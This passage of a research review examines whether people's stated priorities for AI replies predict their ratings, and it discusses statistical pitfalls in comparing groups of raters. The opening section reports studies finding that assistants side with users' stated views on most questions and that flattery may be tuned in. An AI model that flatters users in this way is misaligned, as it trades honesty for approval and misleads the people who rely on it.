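The results may differ because the studies compared the flattering assistant with different baselines. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a neutral version from which they had removed any leftover validation, and the flattering version did better. Naveed and Fain compared assistants with an ordinary one and found that a more candid assistant did worse, but a more flattering one did not do detectably better. Ordinary assistants are already agreeable, and their ordinary assistant sided with the user's stated view on 72% to 80%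 of questions in three tests. People may like roughly as much agreement as they now get, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* likewise suggests that companies have already tuned their models to this level.

There is little evidence on who likes agreement most. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who often used AI and people who rarely did gave the agreeing version similarly high ratings. All the participants in their study and in Naveed and Fain's lived in the US, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution that results could differ in cultures with other norms about support.

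### Creativity

PRISM's participants rated creativity well below factuality on the sliders and seldom asked for it unprompted. But PRISM is poorly suited to studying creativity, because raters who value inventive prose have little chance to reward it in replies about topics such as immigration.

LiteraryTaste, which pairs 60 readers' survey answers with their choices between literary texts, is a better test in this respect. Chung and colleagues included old novels, modern fiction, poems, stories from an online forum and AI-written passages. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (an average kappa of 0.14). If readers differ this much, a survey has plenty of individual taste to predict.

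The researchers trained a small language model on 90 of a reader's 100 choices and tested it on the other 10, repeating this until every choice had been tested. It predicted 75.8% of choices correctly. Another model, trained to predict which text in a pair most of its three readers preferred, was right 67.7% of the time. The version that combined a reader's choices with her survey answers was right only 54.4% of the time. On these figures, individual taste is easier to predict than collective taste, and survey answers are of little use in predicting individual taste.

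But the 75.8% is probably inflated. The researchers trained each model in ten passes, tested it after every pass, and kept the best result on the test set. With only ten pairs in a test set, a model that guessed at random would average about 74% on the best of ten independent attempts. Successive passes are far from independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still be large. The test sets for collective taste had about 200 pairs each, so the best of ten random attempts would average only about 55%. Part of the difference between 75.8% and 67.7% may therefore come from the size of the test sets.

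Logistic regression on numerical representations of the texts, a simpler method that didn't involve picking the best pass, predicted about 62% of individual choices. The survey looks more useful by comparison, since the best model that used it reached 62.4% for readers whose other choices it had seen and 63.4% for readers it had never seen. However, this model starts from weights shared by all readers and uses the survey only to adjust them, so much of its accuracy could come from tastes that most readers have in common.

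Prompting general-purpose language models gives a cleaner comparison. Given five of a reader's choices, o4-mini correctly predicted 56.5% of her others, and adding her survey answers raised this to 59.2%. The same addition raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 55.3% to 57.8%. Chung and colleagues added each reader's demographic details along with the survey, so the gains may not come entirely from stated tastes. Still, the results are consistent with a modest match between the tastes readers describe and the texts they choose.

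In one such match, all nine readers in a cluster said they enjoy crime, mystery or thrillers, and their choices favoured suspense. The researchers noticed this only after sorting the readers by their choices, and they described each cluster's demographics without testing them. For example, all five readers in each of two other clusters had graduate degrees, although the two clusters had different tastes.

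### Literary experts and general readers

The clearest group difference in what people reward is in creative writing. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had rated 1,471 stories or film synopses by humans and AI. They measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, readability, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts that reader had rated higher, and recorded how much the model relied on each feature.

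They then sorted the readers into two clusters using only these feature weights. The split largely followed expertise:

- **General readers**, mostly business students and crowdworkers, fell mainly into a cluster where sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered most.
- **Critics and professional writers** fell mainly into a cluster where variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more.
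- **Literature students** were divided between the two.

The business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, while expert readers preferred it in 13% of comparisons in one dataset and 2% in the other.

The experts and the general readers read different texts. The business students compared synopses by ordinary writers with the output of a small language model. One group of experts compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's, and the other compared stories from *The New Yorker* with AI stories on the same plots. As with PRISM and Community Alignment, different texts alone could produce different feature weights. The groups also used different questionnaires. Experts may well value different things, but some of the separation between the clusters probably comes from the material.

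Marco and colleagues measured only what readers reward, not what they say they value, so their results don't show whether expertise is linked to a wider gap between the two, a narrower one or no difference. If critics said they prize originality and business students said they want an easy read, both groups' ratings would match their stated values. If both groups said they prize originality, only the critics' ratings would match.

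### Which gap has the best support?

The evidence of a gap is strongest for factuality, if the gap means wanting true answers but not reliably rewarding them. People widely say they want truth, but in the puzzle experiment people accepted confident mistakes as readily as correct moves. These findings come from different groups of people, so they can't show whose ratings depart furthest from their stated priorities. They also don't suggest that raters are insincere. In PRISM, raters who put factuality first gave somewhat higher scores to models that seemed factual to others, so at least part of the problem is that raters can't always recognise the truth.

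PRISM and LiteraryTaste each have both stated and revealed preferences on creativity from their participants, and neither shows a strong match between the two. But LiteraryTaste has only 60 readers, and PRISM contains little creative writing. PRISM's 95% interval for creativity runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, which includes both no match and a match as good as the average attribute's.

The gap in honesty is the most discussed of the three but has the least direct evidence. Raters mildly favour agreement, though not in every dataset. Establishing a gap also requires knowing whether the same raters wanted candour, which PRISM didn't measure. One more slider, such as "It is important that an AI language model tells me when it thinks I am wrong", would have provided this information for about 1,400 people.

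## Testing whether the gap differs between groups

In PRISM as a whole, the correspondence for factuality is 0.71 when researchers measure factuality by other people's perceptions of each model. That could be the average of 1.4 in one group of raters and zero in another. To find out, researchers have to add the group to the regression that predicts the weights in people's ratings from their stated priorities.

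### Adding the group to the regression

So far, the weight that a rater gives an attribute has depended only on her stated priority. With two groups, the equation gains two terms:

weight = β + γ × priority + δ × group + θ × priority × group.

Here "group" is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, so the equation describes two lines:

Group A: weight = β + γ × priority

Group B: weight = (β + δ) + (γ + θ) × priority

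δ is the difference in what the groups reward, among raters with the same stated priority. θ is the difference in correspondence. If θ is zero, a higher slider setting predicts the same number of extra rating points in both groups, however much the groups differ in other ways.

In the original version of the hypothetical North and South example, Northerners gave 12 extra points for accuracy wherever they set the slider, while Southerners gave 4 if they had set it to 75 and 12 if they had set it to 95. Measuring slider settings relative to their overall average of 85 gives β = 12, γ = 0, δ = −4 and θ = 0.4. Here γ is zero and θ is positive because the sliders predict ratings only in South.

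In the other version, North's sliders stayed at 75 and 95 with bonuses of 8 and 16, while South's sliders dropped to 55 and 75 with bonuses of 4 and 12. Both lines have a slope of 0.4, so θ is zero. δ is +4 because a Southerner who sets the slider to 75 gives 12 points, while a Northerner who does the same gives 8. Southerners give 4 points less on average only because they also say they care less about accuracy. A researcher who wants the difference in average bonuses has to measure each rater's priority relative to the average for that rater's group.

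To fit the equation, the researcher multiplies each of the four terms by the attribute's value in each reply and includes the products as predictors in the regression that compares replies to the same prompt. The regression doesn't need separate terms for priority and group because they are the same for all replies in a conversation, so the conversation effect already absorbs them.

With more than two groups, one serves as the baseline and every other group gets its own δ and θ. Four regions and seven attributes give 21 values of θ to test, and about one of them would look statistically significant by chance even if the regions were identical. It is safer to name the groups in advance and test the average θ over the seven attributes, as Chen and colleagues did with γ. For age, it is better to enter the number of years than to split people into young and old, because a cutoff at 40 would put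 a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old in different groups.

### How a difference in rewards becomes a "difference in the gap"

Suppose a researcher surveys graduates and non-graduates about factuality and then measures how many extra points they give accurate replies.

| Hypothetical group | Points if slider is at 75 | Points if slider is at 95 | Average slider | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
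| Graduates | 8 | 16 | 85 | 12 |
| Non-graduates | 4 | 12 | 85 | 8 |

Graduates and non-graduates give factuality the same average importance on the sliders, but non-graduates' ratings reward it a third less (δ = −4). This doesn't show that non-graduates' ratings depart further from what they say they want, because nobody knows how many points in the ratings a slider setting of 85 should correspond to. If the right number were 8, graduates' ratings would be the ones that depart. In both groups, 20 more points on the slider go with 8 more points in the ratings, so θ is zero and the sliders are equally informative about both groups.

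A researcher can make the same mistake in a regression by including θ but omitting δ. Without δ, the equation can represent the 4-point difference only as a difference in slope. Fitted to the table above with raw slider settings, it gives a correspondence of 0.42 for graduates and 0.38 for non-graduates, when the true figure is 0.40 for both. In a large enough study, this spurious difference would be statistically significant.

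Centring each slider on its average across raters would prevent the error in this example. Relative priorities don't reliably prevent it, even though they look centred. They compare a rater's factuality slider with her other sliders, and most people put factuality above their own average, so the typical relative priority for factuality is positive, not zero. The researcher still has to include δ.

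### How large a difference PRISM could detect

Chen and colleagues repeated their test of text proxies separately in PRISM's census-based American and British samples. The average correspondence was 0.07 in the US, with a standard error of 0.22, and 0.08 in the UK, with a standard error of 0.19. They didn't test the difference between the countries, but we can estimate roughly what such a test could find from their figures.

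For two separate groups of people, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.22² + 0.19²) = 0.29.

The estimated difference between the two countries is 0.01, with a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.58. The data are therefore compatible with a correspondence half a point higher in either country. For comparison, the average correspondence across all of PRISM on this measure is only 0.09.

An estimated difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as distinguishable from chance. A study would still miss a true difference of that size half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for 80% of studies to detect it, which is the usual standard. For the two countries, that is 2.8 × 0.29, or roughly 0.8. If the true difference were 0.2, which would be large for this measure,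 a study of this size would detect it about one time in nine.

The perceived-attribute profiles are better for this test because with them PRISM does show a match (0.93, with a standard error of 0.23). Splitting the participants into two equal halves raises the standard error to 0.33 in each half and to 0.46 for the difference between them. Unequal groups increase the standard error of the difference further, because the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. The last three rows of the table assume that ratings are equally noisy in every group.

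| Comparison | Measure | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference found in 80% of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK samples | Text proxies | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| Two equal halves of PRISM | Profiles | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| A tenth of PRISM and everyone else | Profiles | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| 50 people and everyone else | Profiles | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Comparing two equal halves of PRISM's participants would detect an extreme difference, in which one half's sliders predict nothing and the other half's predict twice as much as average. If the match were twice as strong in one half as in the other (1.24 against 0.62), a developer deciding whose settings to trust would want to know, but the comparison would detect the difference only about 27% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take around 5,900 raters, more than four times as many as PRISM has, each with as many conversations as PRISM's participants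 had. A group of 50, such as PRISM's participants from the Nordic countries, is too small for any plausible difference to be detected.

These figures are for the average over seven attributes. For a single attribute, such as factuality, the difference would have to be larger still.

Low power also makes it easy to find differences that aren't there. Only a test of the difference between groups can support a claim that they differ; testing each group separately can't. Suppose a researcher estimates the correspondence between stated priorities and ratings as 1.10 in women and 0.50 in men, each with a standard error of 0.33. The estimate is clearly above zero for women but not for men. Yet the difference between them is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.46, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a fifth of the time.

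### Does experience with AI improve the match?

People who often use language models have had more chances to learn what they like, so their stated priorities might predict their ratings better. Chen and colleagues put this hypothesis in their analysis plan, though they treat the results as exploratory. They compared participants by self-reported familiarity with language models and by how often they used them.

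| Comparison | Difference in average correspondence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Very familiar minus not familiar | −0.26 | 0.255 |
| Very familiar minus somewhat familiar | 0.01 | 0.968 |
| Weekly users or more often, minus everyone else | −0.08 | 0.630 |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero. The largest is in the opposite direction to the one hypothesized, since the match is slightly weaker among the people who knew language models best.

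This is the most direct published test of θ in ratings of AI responses, but it is weak. Only about 10% of participants said they weren't familiar with language models. The p-value for the first row implies a standard error of about 0.23, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 0.64 or more, which is seven times the average correspondence for text proxies.

Text proxies were also unlikely to reveal a difference, because most of them barely track what people perceive. Experts and novices could both show a correspondence near zero even if the experts' ratings matched their priorities well. The same problem affects the American and British figures. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat either comparison with the profiles, where a difference would have been easier to detect, and they don't report a test of θ by age, gender, ethnicity or education on any measure.

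Researchers also cannot get a better comparison by going back to the same people, because by 2025 almost all of those who returned for PRISM-X had used a language model.

### Self-reports and choices about kidney patients

One study has compared self-reported with inferred weights across groups of people, though it used choices about kidney allocation, not AI responses. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, alcohol use and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over about a week.

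The design solves PRISM's main problem because someone who finishes all five sessions has made 300 choices between patients whose features mostly vary at random, which is enough to estimate that person's own weights. The researchers trained a model on each participant's choices and calculated how much each feature affected its predictions. At the end of the fifth session, participants reported their weights by scoring each feature's influence and ranking the features, and they could also describe their strategy in writing.

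Keswani and colleagues then compared the size of the mismatch across four categories of participant, based on their choices rather than their demographics. The researchers split participants at the median by how consistently they answered six repeated choices, and split them again by how similar the models of their choices were from one session to the next. Crossing the two splits gives the four categories.

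| Form of self-report | Do the four categories differ in mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Importance scores | Borderline (p = 0.05) |
| Ranking of features | No detectable difference (p = 0.65) |
| Written strategy | No detectable difference (p = 0.25) |

With three tests, a single p-value of 0.05 is close to what chance would produce. Only the 132 people who finished all five sessions gave self-reports. If they fell into the categories in the same proportions as the full sample of 404, two categories had fewer than 20 people each.

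In the borderline result, the mismatch for importance scores was larger among people who answered the repeated questions consistently. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people based their choices on very few features but reported that more of them mattered, while the less consistent people used many features and reported doing so.

That doesn't necessarily mean inconsistent people know themselves better. Someone who chooses almost at random will appear to give all eight features a little weight. If she also rates all eight as fairly important, her self-report will closely match her inferred weights, though neither contains much information. A small distance between two flat profiles doesn't establish correspondence, which requires that people who report giving a feature more weight also give it more weight when they choose.

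The researchers recorded participants' age, race and gender but didn't compare the mismatch across them. Their method would work for that comparison if someone replaced the patients with AI responses and recruited enough people from each group.

### Groups that favour different models

Evidence that groups *reward* different things is easier to find. PRISM ranked the 21 models separately for different groups of participants, using 6,669 opening prompts from 1,246 people. The prompts were chosen so that each person contributed equal numbers of free, value-related and controversial conversations.

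Their method ranks models using a random walk. At each step, the walker picks another model and is more likely to move there if raters usually preferred it to the current one. A model's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there, so beating a strong model raises its score more than beating a weak one.

Several models ranked differently from group to group. Llama-2-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Ranks can overstate such differences, because a small change in score can move a model several places if the models around it are about equally popular. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from PRISM, almost any of the top ten models could come first. Some of PRISM's regional groups are about that size, so part of the difference in ranks is probably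 noise.

Rankings also matter when one group chooses for another. The researchers simulated panels of 100 raters, and each panel picked a favourite model for everyone in the American sample. All-white panels did better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. So differences in what groups' ratings reward can have consequences even if every group's ratings match its stated priorities equally well.

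These rankings can't establish whether the match between stated priorities and ratings differs between groups. People in Africa might rank Mistral-7b highly because they have different priorities and rate accordingly, or because their ratings have little to do with their priorities. A model also has many properties, and its rank doesn't show which of them people liked.

### Explaining two regional preferences

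Findeis and colleagues tried to find out which properties were responsible. They took the results from two regions, which they left unnamed. Group A ranks Mistral-7b unusually high, and group B ranks Llama-2-7b unusually low. The researchers then used their method to turn each group's choices into written principles.

For group A, they used 30 pairs of replies in which a member of the group had preferred Mistral-7b's reply to another model's. For group B, they used 80 pairs in which a member had preferred another model's reply to Llama-2-7b's. Most of the principles for group A favoured concise replies, while those for group B varied more and often favoured detail. They then prompted GPT-4o to reproduce each group's choices with that group's principles, with the other group's, and with none.

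| Choices to reproduce | With group A's principles | With no principles | With group B's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 37.9% | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Each group's own principles work best, as expected, because Findeis and colleagues tested them on the same pairs that had produced them. The improvement over using no principles is about six pairs for group A and three or four for group B. The researchers had too few pairs to set some aside for testing. They consider testing on the same pairs acceptable when the aim is to describe data rather than predict new choices.

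The selection of pairs is a bigger problem. Mistral-7b wins all 30 of group A's pairs, so any principle that describes how Mistral-7b writes will fit them. If Mistral-7b tends to write shorter replies than its rivals, "prefer the concise reply" will predict the raters' choices well whether they cared about length, tone or something else. The same principle would probably do just as well on pairs from any other region in which Mistral-7b won. To explain why group A likes this model *more than other people do*, the researchers would have needed to compare all the group's choices involving Mistral-7b, including those it lost, with everyone else's.

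Findeis and colleagues offer the principles only as possible explanations, and warn that people could pick whichever explanation of a demographic group supports a prejudice.

Even if group A prefers concise replies and group B prefers detailed ones, that is a difference in what their ratings reward, and PRISM had no slider for conciseness to compare with those ratings. The comments participants wrote after each conversation would allow a better test. Across PRISM, people who asked for shorter replies gave less weight to length in their ratings. A researcher could add region to that analysis to see whether such requests predict the weight on length equally well in Africa, Asia and elsewhere.

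### Similar choices across groups

Different groups sometimes reward the same things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on everyday dilemmas that someone might bring to an AI. In one dilemma, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as his team asks whether to admit his fear or hide it. Raters chose which of two actions they thought was better, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness.

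The groups made similar choices. Raters from England and the US both favoured the empathetic action 42% of the time, and women did so 41% of the time and men 43%. The differences on assertiveness and impulsiveness were just as small. Some differences were larger. Raters aged 18 to 34 favoured the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older age groups, and raters from England favoured controlling one's emotions 50% of the time, compared with 46% for raters from the US.

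Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups, but averages over hundreds of dilemmas can hide disagreement. If younger people would comfort a friend and confront a boss, and older people would do the reverse, both groups would pick the empathetic action half the time. The raters were also mostly from the US and the UK, so the results show little about how much choices vary across cultures.

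The regional differences in PRISM don't contradict this, because PRISM's participants scored whole replies, while Taubenfeld and colleagues asked only which of two short actions was better. People could agree about what a frightened manager should do and still want the advice written differently. Taubenfeld and colleagues also didn't ask raters how much they valued empathy or assertiveness in general, so we can't use their results to test whether the match between what raters say they value and what they choose varies by group.

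### What happened to sex differences in speed dating

When people describe their ideal partner or judge photographs, men put more weight on looks than women do, and women put more weight on earning prospects. This difference seems to disappear when people make real choices, and psychologists have argued about it for years. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel asked students about their ideals and then had them meet potential partners at speed-dating events.

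The students' stated ideals showed the usual sex differences, but good looks and good earning prospects raised men's and women's interest in the people they met by about the same amount. Individual students' stated ideals also did not predict what attracted them at the event.

Men and women differed in what they said they wanted but not detectably in what they rewarded. Across all the students, the correspondence between what they said and what they rewarded was close to zero, which gives no reason to think that it was better or worse for men than for women. One of the best-known cases of a group difference that appears only in stated preferences is therefore not evidence that the gap differs between the sexes, which would be a nonzero θ in the regression.

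Other researchers have disputed the result. Two years earlier, *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues, 2006) had reported a speed-dating experiment in which men responded more to looks and women gave more weight to intelligence. Eastwick later worked on a meta-analysis covering speed dates and people's feelings about their current partners. According to UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013), looks mattered equally to men and women. Earning prospects also mattered equally to both, but less than looks did. Eastwick accepts that looks matter more to men when people are browsing online profiles of strangers, but says the difference "completely evaporates" once people have met.

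Li, Yong and colleagues argued in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages* (2013) that the speed-dating studies had offered people too narrow a range of partners. They proposed that men and women like similar things in an ideal partner but differ in what they insist on avoiding. Students at a speed-dating event may all be reasonably attractive and have decent prospects, so nobody has to reject anyone for lacking either. When Li and colleagues included people at the low end of looks and status, men's choices depended more on looks and women's more on status. People who had said they valued one of these traits more also gave it more weight when choosing.

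Neither side has clearly won the dispute, but it shows that a difference in what groups of raters say they want may not carry over to what they reward. Men in PRISM asked for kindness and support less often than women did, but they may not score kind replies any lower than women do. Nobody has published that comparison, although PRISM contains all the data needed for it.

The result also depends on the options raters choose from. If Li and colleagues are right, the same people can appear to ignore their stated preferences in one setting and follow them in another, because only the second includes options bad enough to reject. Similarly, two groups of raters could appear to reward safety equally because every model they rated was reasonably safe.

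## Ruling out other causes of an apparent difference

PRISM's participants could rate only replies to their own questions. If two groups ask different questions, stated preferences may seem to predict one group's ratings better than the other's, even if both groups would rate any given reply the same. Inconsistent ratings, too few ratings per person and running many statistical tests can create the same false impression. Recruiting more people would not remove most of these problems.

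### Groups that ask about different things

Kirk and colleagues checked whether different people bring different topics to an AI. They sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics by meaning, excluding the 30% that fitted none. They then estimated how much each background characteristic changed the chance of someone raising each topic, holding the type of conversation and the person's other characteristics constant. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

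These differences matter because the weight raters give a feature depends on the request. Chen and colleagues found that each standard deviation (SD) of response length adds 1.68 more points to a rating when the subject is controversial. It also adds 0.96 more points in conversations about the participant's values, and 1.38 more for each SD of prompt length. Relevance to the prompt adds 1.43 fewer points when the subject is controversial.

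In a hypothetical example, everyone in two groups, East and West, has identical preferences, but a quarter of East's conversations are about controversial subjects, compared with three-quarters of West's. If the length weight is 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects, West's average length weight will be 0.5 × 1.68 = 0.84 points higher than East's, even though raters in both groups like long replies equally.

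The groups will appear to differ in correspondence, as well as in what they reward, if the sliders predict ratings better for some requests than for others. Suppose that on everyday questions each extra unit of priority for factuality adds 2 points to the weight a rater gives it (γ = 2), while on controversial questions it adds nothing (γ = 0).

| Group | Everyday questions | Controversial questions | Correspondence the researcher finds |
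|---|---|---|---|
| East | 75% | 25% | 1.5 |
| West | 25% | 75% | 0.5 |

The researcher would conclude that the sliders are three times as informative in East. If the groups swapped questions, the result would reverse.

Nobody knows whether correspondence varies this much with the request. Chen and colleagues compared controversial conversations with all others. The safety slider's link with the weight on refusal language was 0.35 in controversial conversations and 0.44 in the rest. Its link with caution phrases was 0.19 in both. The standard errors were 0.23 to 0.29, so these estimates are compatible with a fairly large difference or none.

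A researcher can detect the problem by tabulating each group's topics, conversation types and prompt lengths. The usual correction lets the weight on each feature vary with the type of request, which would remove West's extra 0.84 points for length but leave the false difference in correspondence. To remove both, the regression also has to let γ vary with the type of request. Alternatively, the researcher can reweight the conversations so that both groups have the same mix.

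PRISM's quota of two conversations of each type helps balance conversation types across groups, and Kirk and colleagues released a balanced subset that excludes people who didn't follow the quota. Topics can still differ within a type, because one person's controversial subject may be abortion and another's may be a football club.

### Same prompts, same replies

Comparing groups is safer when both rate the same replies to the same prompts. In PRISM, people shared prompts only by accident. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of prompts in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked, in effect, "Does God exist?", and their preferences still differed. However, the software chose the models at random, so the fourteen didn't all see the same replies, and fourteen people are far too few to establish a difference between groups.

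In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) say they built Community Alignment partly so that different raters would judge the same replies. The researchers supplied some of the prompts, and raters wrote the others. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. If two groups choose differently within such a set, the difference can't come from their prompts or the models' replies. Ten raters are too few to compare two groups on one prompt, but researchers can pool the comparison over thousands of prompts.

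Raters in different countries usually read different languages, so a difference in their ratings may come partly from the language. For a separate survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Zhang and colleagues had 60 prompts and their replies professionally translated into each country's language. This keeps the content nearly the same, but a reply that sounds friendly in Portuguese may sound stiff in Hindi.

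Comparing groups also requires replies that express what each group values. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the values expressed in sets of four replies that models had produced independently. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that put economic and physical security first. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

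Suppose a secular group and a traditional group both say that an AI should reflect their values. If the replies vary in how strongly they express secular values and none expresses traditional ones, only the secular group can give higher ratings to replies that reflect its values. The traditional group's ratings will then seem only weakly related to its slider answers. To check for this, a researcher can ask members of each group how well the replies fit their values and see whether the judgements vary about as much in both groups.

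A drawback of shared prompts is that people rate answers to questions they might never ask. A rater with no interest in a question may also score the answers carelessly.

### Raters who contradict themselves

For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues define inconsistency as scoring nearly identical material at least 15 points apart. The 44 cases they found can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap that large.

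Planned repeats show how often people change their answers to the same question. Keswani and colleagues showed participants the same six choices between kidney patients twice in every session, shuffling the order of the patients and their features to keep people from recognising the repeats. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was hard. The researchers' models were least accurate at predicting the choices of the least stable participants. The rate for scores of AI replies could be quite different, since these were moral choices with only two options.

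Ghafouri and colleagues use their other definition for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale of 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared the spread of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of the same size.

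A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts. Raters with above-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the rest. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of the effect probably comes from borderline prompts whose verdicts would flip with any change of panel, because some verdicts also flipped when the researchers simulated panels of five raters using only the *less* consistent half. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many verdicts were wrong. The ratio also penalises raters who draw distinctions. A rater may think it harmless to ask where a bank's chief executive went to college and very harmful to ask for a school pupil's personal details. Her privacy scores will vary widely, while someone who gives every privacy question 80 will look perfectly consistent. A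 filter based on this ratio can therefore remove people for their opinions.

The filter could also remove more people from one group than from another. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological characteristics explained little of the variation in the ratio among 97 raters. But there was little variation to explain, with an SD of about 0.09 between raters after the model accounted for theme and background. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.024, so chance could explain the difference. If the estimate were exact, though, removing everyone above the median from a sample with equal numbers of women and men would remove roughly 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The data therefore don't show that the filter treats groups equally. Researchers who filter should report how many people they removed from each group and give the results with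 and without the filter.

Even without a filter, inconsistency can distort a comparison of correspondence. Careless slider settings shrink the measured γ to its true value times the sliders' reliability, which is the share of the differences between raters that is real. If the true γ is 1 in both groups and the reliability is 0.9 in East and 0.6 in West, the researcher will find 0.9 and 0.6. Random variation around a rater's true scores doesn't shrink γ, but scores unrelated to the replies do. If 30% of West's scores are random clicks, West's feature weights and its γ both fall by about 30%.

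Some researchers measure the match as a correlation between raters' sliders and their individual weights. Any of these kinds of inconsistency will shrink a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(slider reliability × weight reliability).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and slider reliability is 0.8 in both groups, but weight reliability is 0.6 in East and 0.2 in West. The observed correlations will be 0.35 in East and 0.20 in West, and people in East will seem to know themselves much better.

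To correct for this, a researcher needs to repeat some sliders and some replies in each group and use the repeats to estimate the reliabilities. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items after they first appeared, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater to judge individuals. PRISM's participants scored about 21 opening replies each, so repeating 5% would have meant one repeat per person. One repeat gives almost no information about a person's consistency, but several hundred would be enough to compare the consistency of two large groups.

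### Six conversations per person

The correlation between halves of a person's PRISM conversations is near zero for length and averages 0.02 over all twelve features. Yet Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences between people in how they weigh five of the features. The differences were largest for length, where individual weights average 5.56 points with an estimated standard deviation of 4.4. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one rater in ten prefers shorter replies.

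Both findings can be true because it is easier to show that people differ than to show who differs from whom. Half of a participant's data covers only about three conversations. If two replies in one of them have 57 and 60 words and the rater happens to score them 30 points apart, her apparent preference for length will be very strong. With 1,396 people, a statistical model can still detect that preferences vary more than they would from chance differences like this one.

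Chen and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating ratings with lasting differences of the size they had estimated. Their test detected the differences in length weights in all 50 simulated datasets. But in similar simulations, the halves correlated at only 0.044 for length, which implies that the error in each half's estimate was nearly five times as large as the real spread between people.

The kinds of prompts raters usually write don't seem to explain the differences either, since the differences barely changed when the model allowed for conversation type and prompt length. However, the evidence for lasting differences depends on the model's assumptions. A simpler method with fewer assumptions gave a range for length that was consistent with no lasting differences.

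This unreliability limits any correlation between sliders and individual weights. A correlation of 0.02 between halves implies a reliability of about 0.04 for weights estimated from all of a person's conversations. Even if the sliders were error-free and matched people's true weights exactly, the observed correlation would be only √0.04 = 0.2. A group that held twice as many conversations would reach about 0.28, and its members would appear to know their own tastes better.

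Measuring each rater's mismatch as the distance between her slider settings, which record what she says she wants, and the weights estimated from her ratings can overstate the mismatch, because error adds to the distance. A rater with three conversations has about 1.4 times as much error in her weights as a rater with six. If one group dropped out of the study earlier, its gap would look wider because its members had rated fewer conversations.

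The best correction is to estimate the match from all raters at once, using the regression with θ, the term for a difference in correspondence, instead of calculating individual weights. A group with fewer conversations then gets a wider interval but not a smaller γ. A researcher who needs individual weights can discard conversations at random until the groups have equal numbers, but for the weights to be useful, raters would need to hold many more conversations than Community Alignment's median of 26. Going by the simulation, it would take about 60 per person before half of the variation in estimated length weights was real.

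Participants' stated reasons for choosing a reply had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves of the data, making them far more repeatable than the weights inferred from their choices. This doesn't show that people's stated reasons are steadier than their preferences, because participants reported their reasons directly on a slider, while each weight had to be inferred from a few noisy comparisons.

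### Thirty-five chances to find a difference

A researcher who compares correspondence for seven attributes between younger and older raters, women and men, White and non-White raters, graduates and non-graduates, and two regions runs 35 tests. If no group differs from any other, about 35 × 0.05 = 1.75 of them will still look significant. The chance of at least one false finding, if the tests are independent, is

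1 − 0.95^35 = 83%.

Trying text proxies, fitted combinations and perceived-attribute profiles triples the number of tests to 105, and about five of them will look significant by chance. The researcher could then report only that the gap on creativity is wider among women, without disclosing the other 104 tests.

One sign of this problem is that the share of significant results is close to what chance would produce. In the analysis of PRISM's topics, 11% of estimates passed a 1% threshold, so some of those differences are very likely real. Two significant results out of 35 would not support that conclusion.

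The Holm correction, which Chen and colleagues use, adjusts individual p-values for the number of tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. For example, raters who gave helpfulness a higher relative priority also gave more weight to relevance, with a p-value of 0.02. Because Chen and colleagues tested seven attributes, the corrected value is 0.15, which is no longer significant. If 0.02 had been the smallest of 35 p-values, the corrected value would have been about 0.7.

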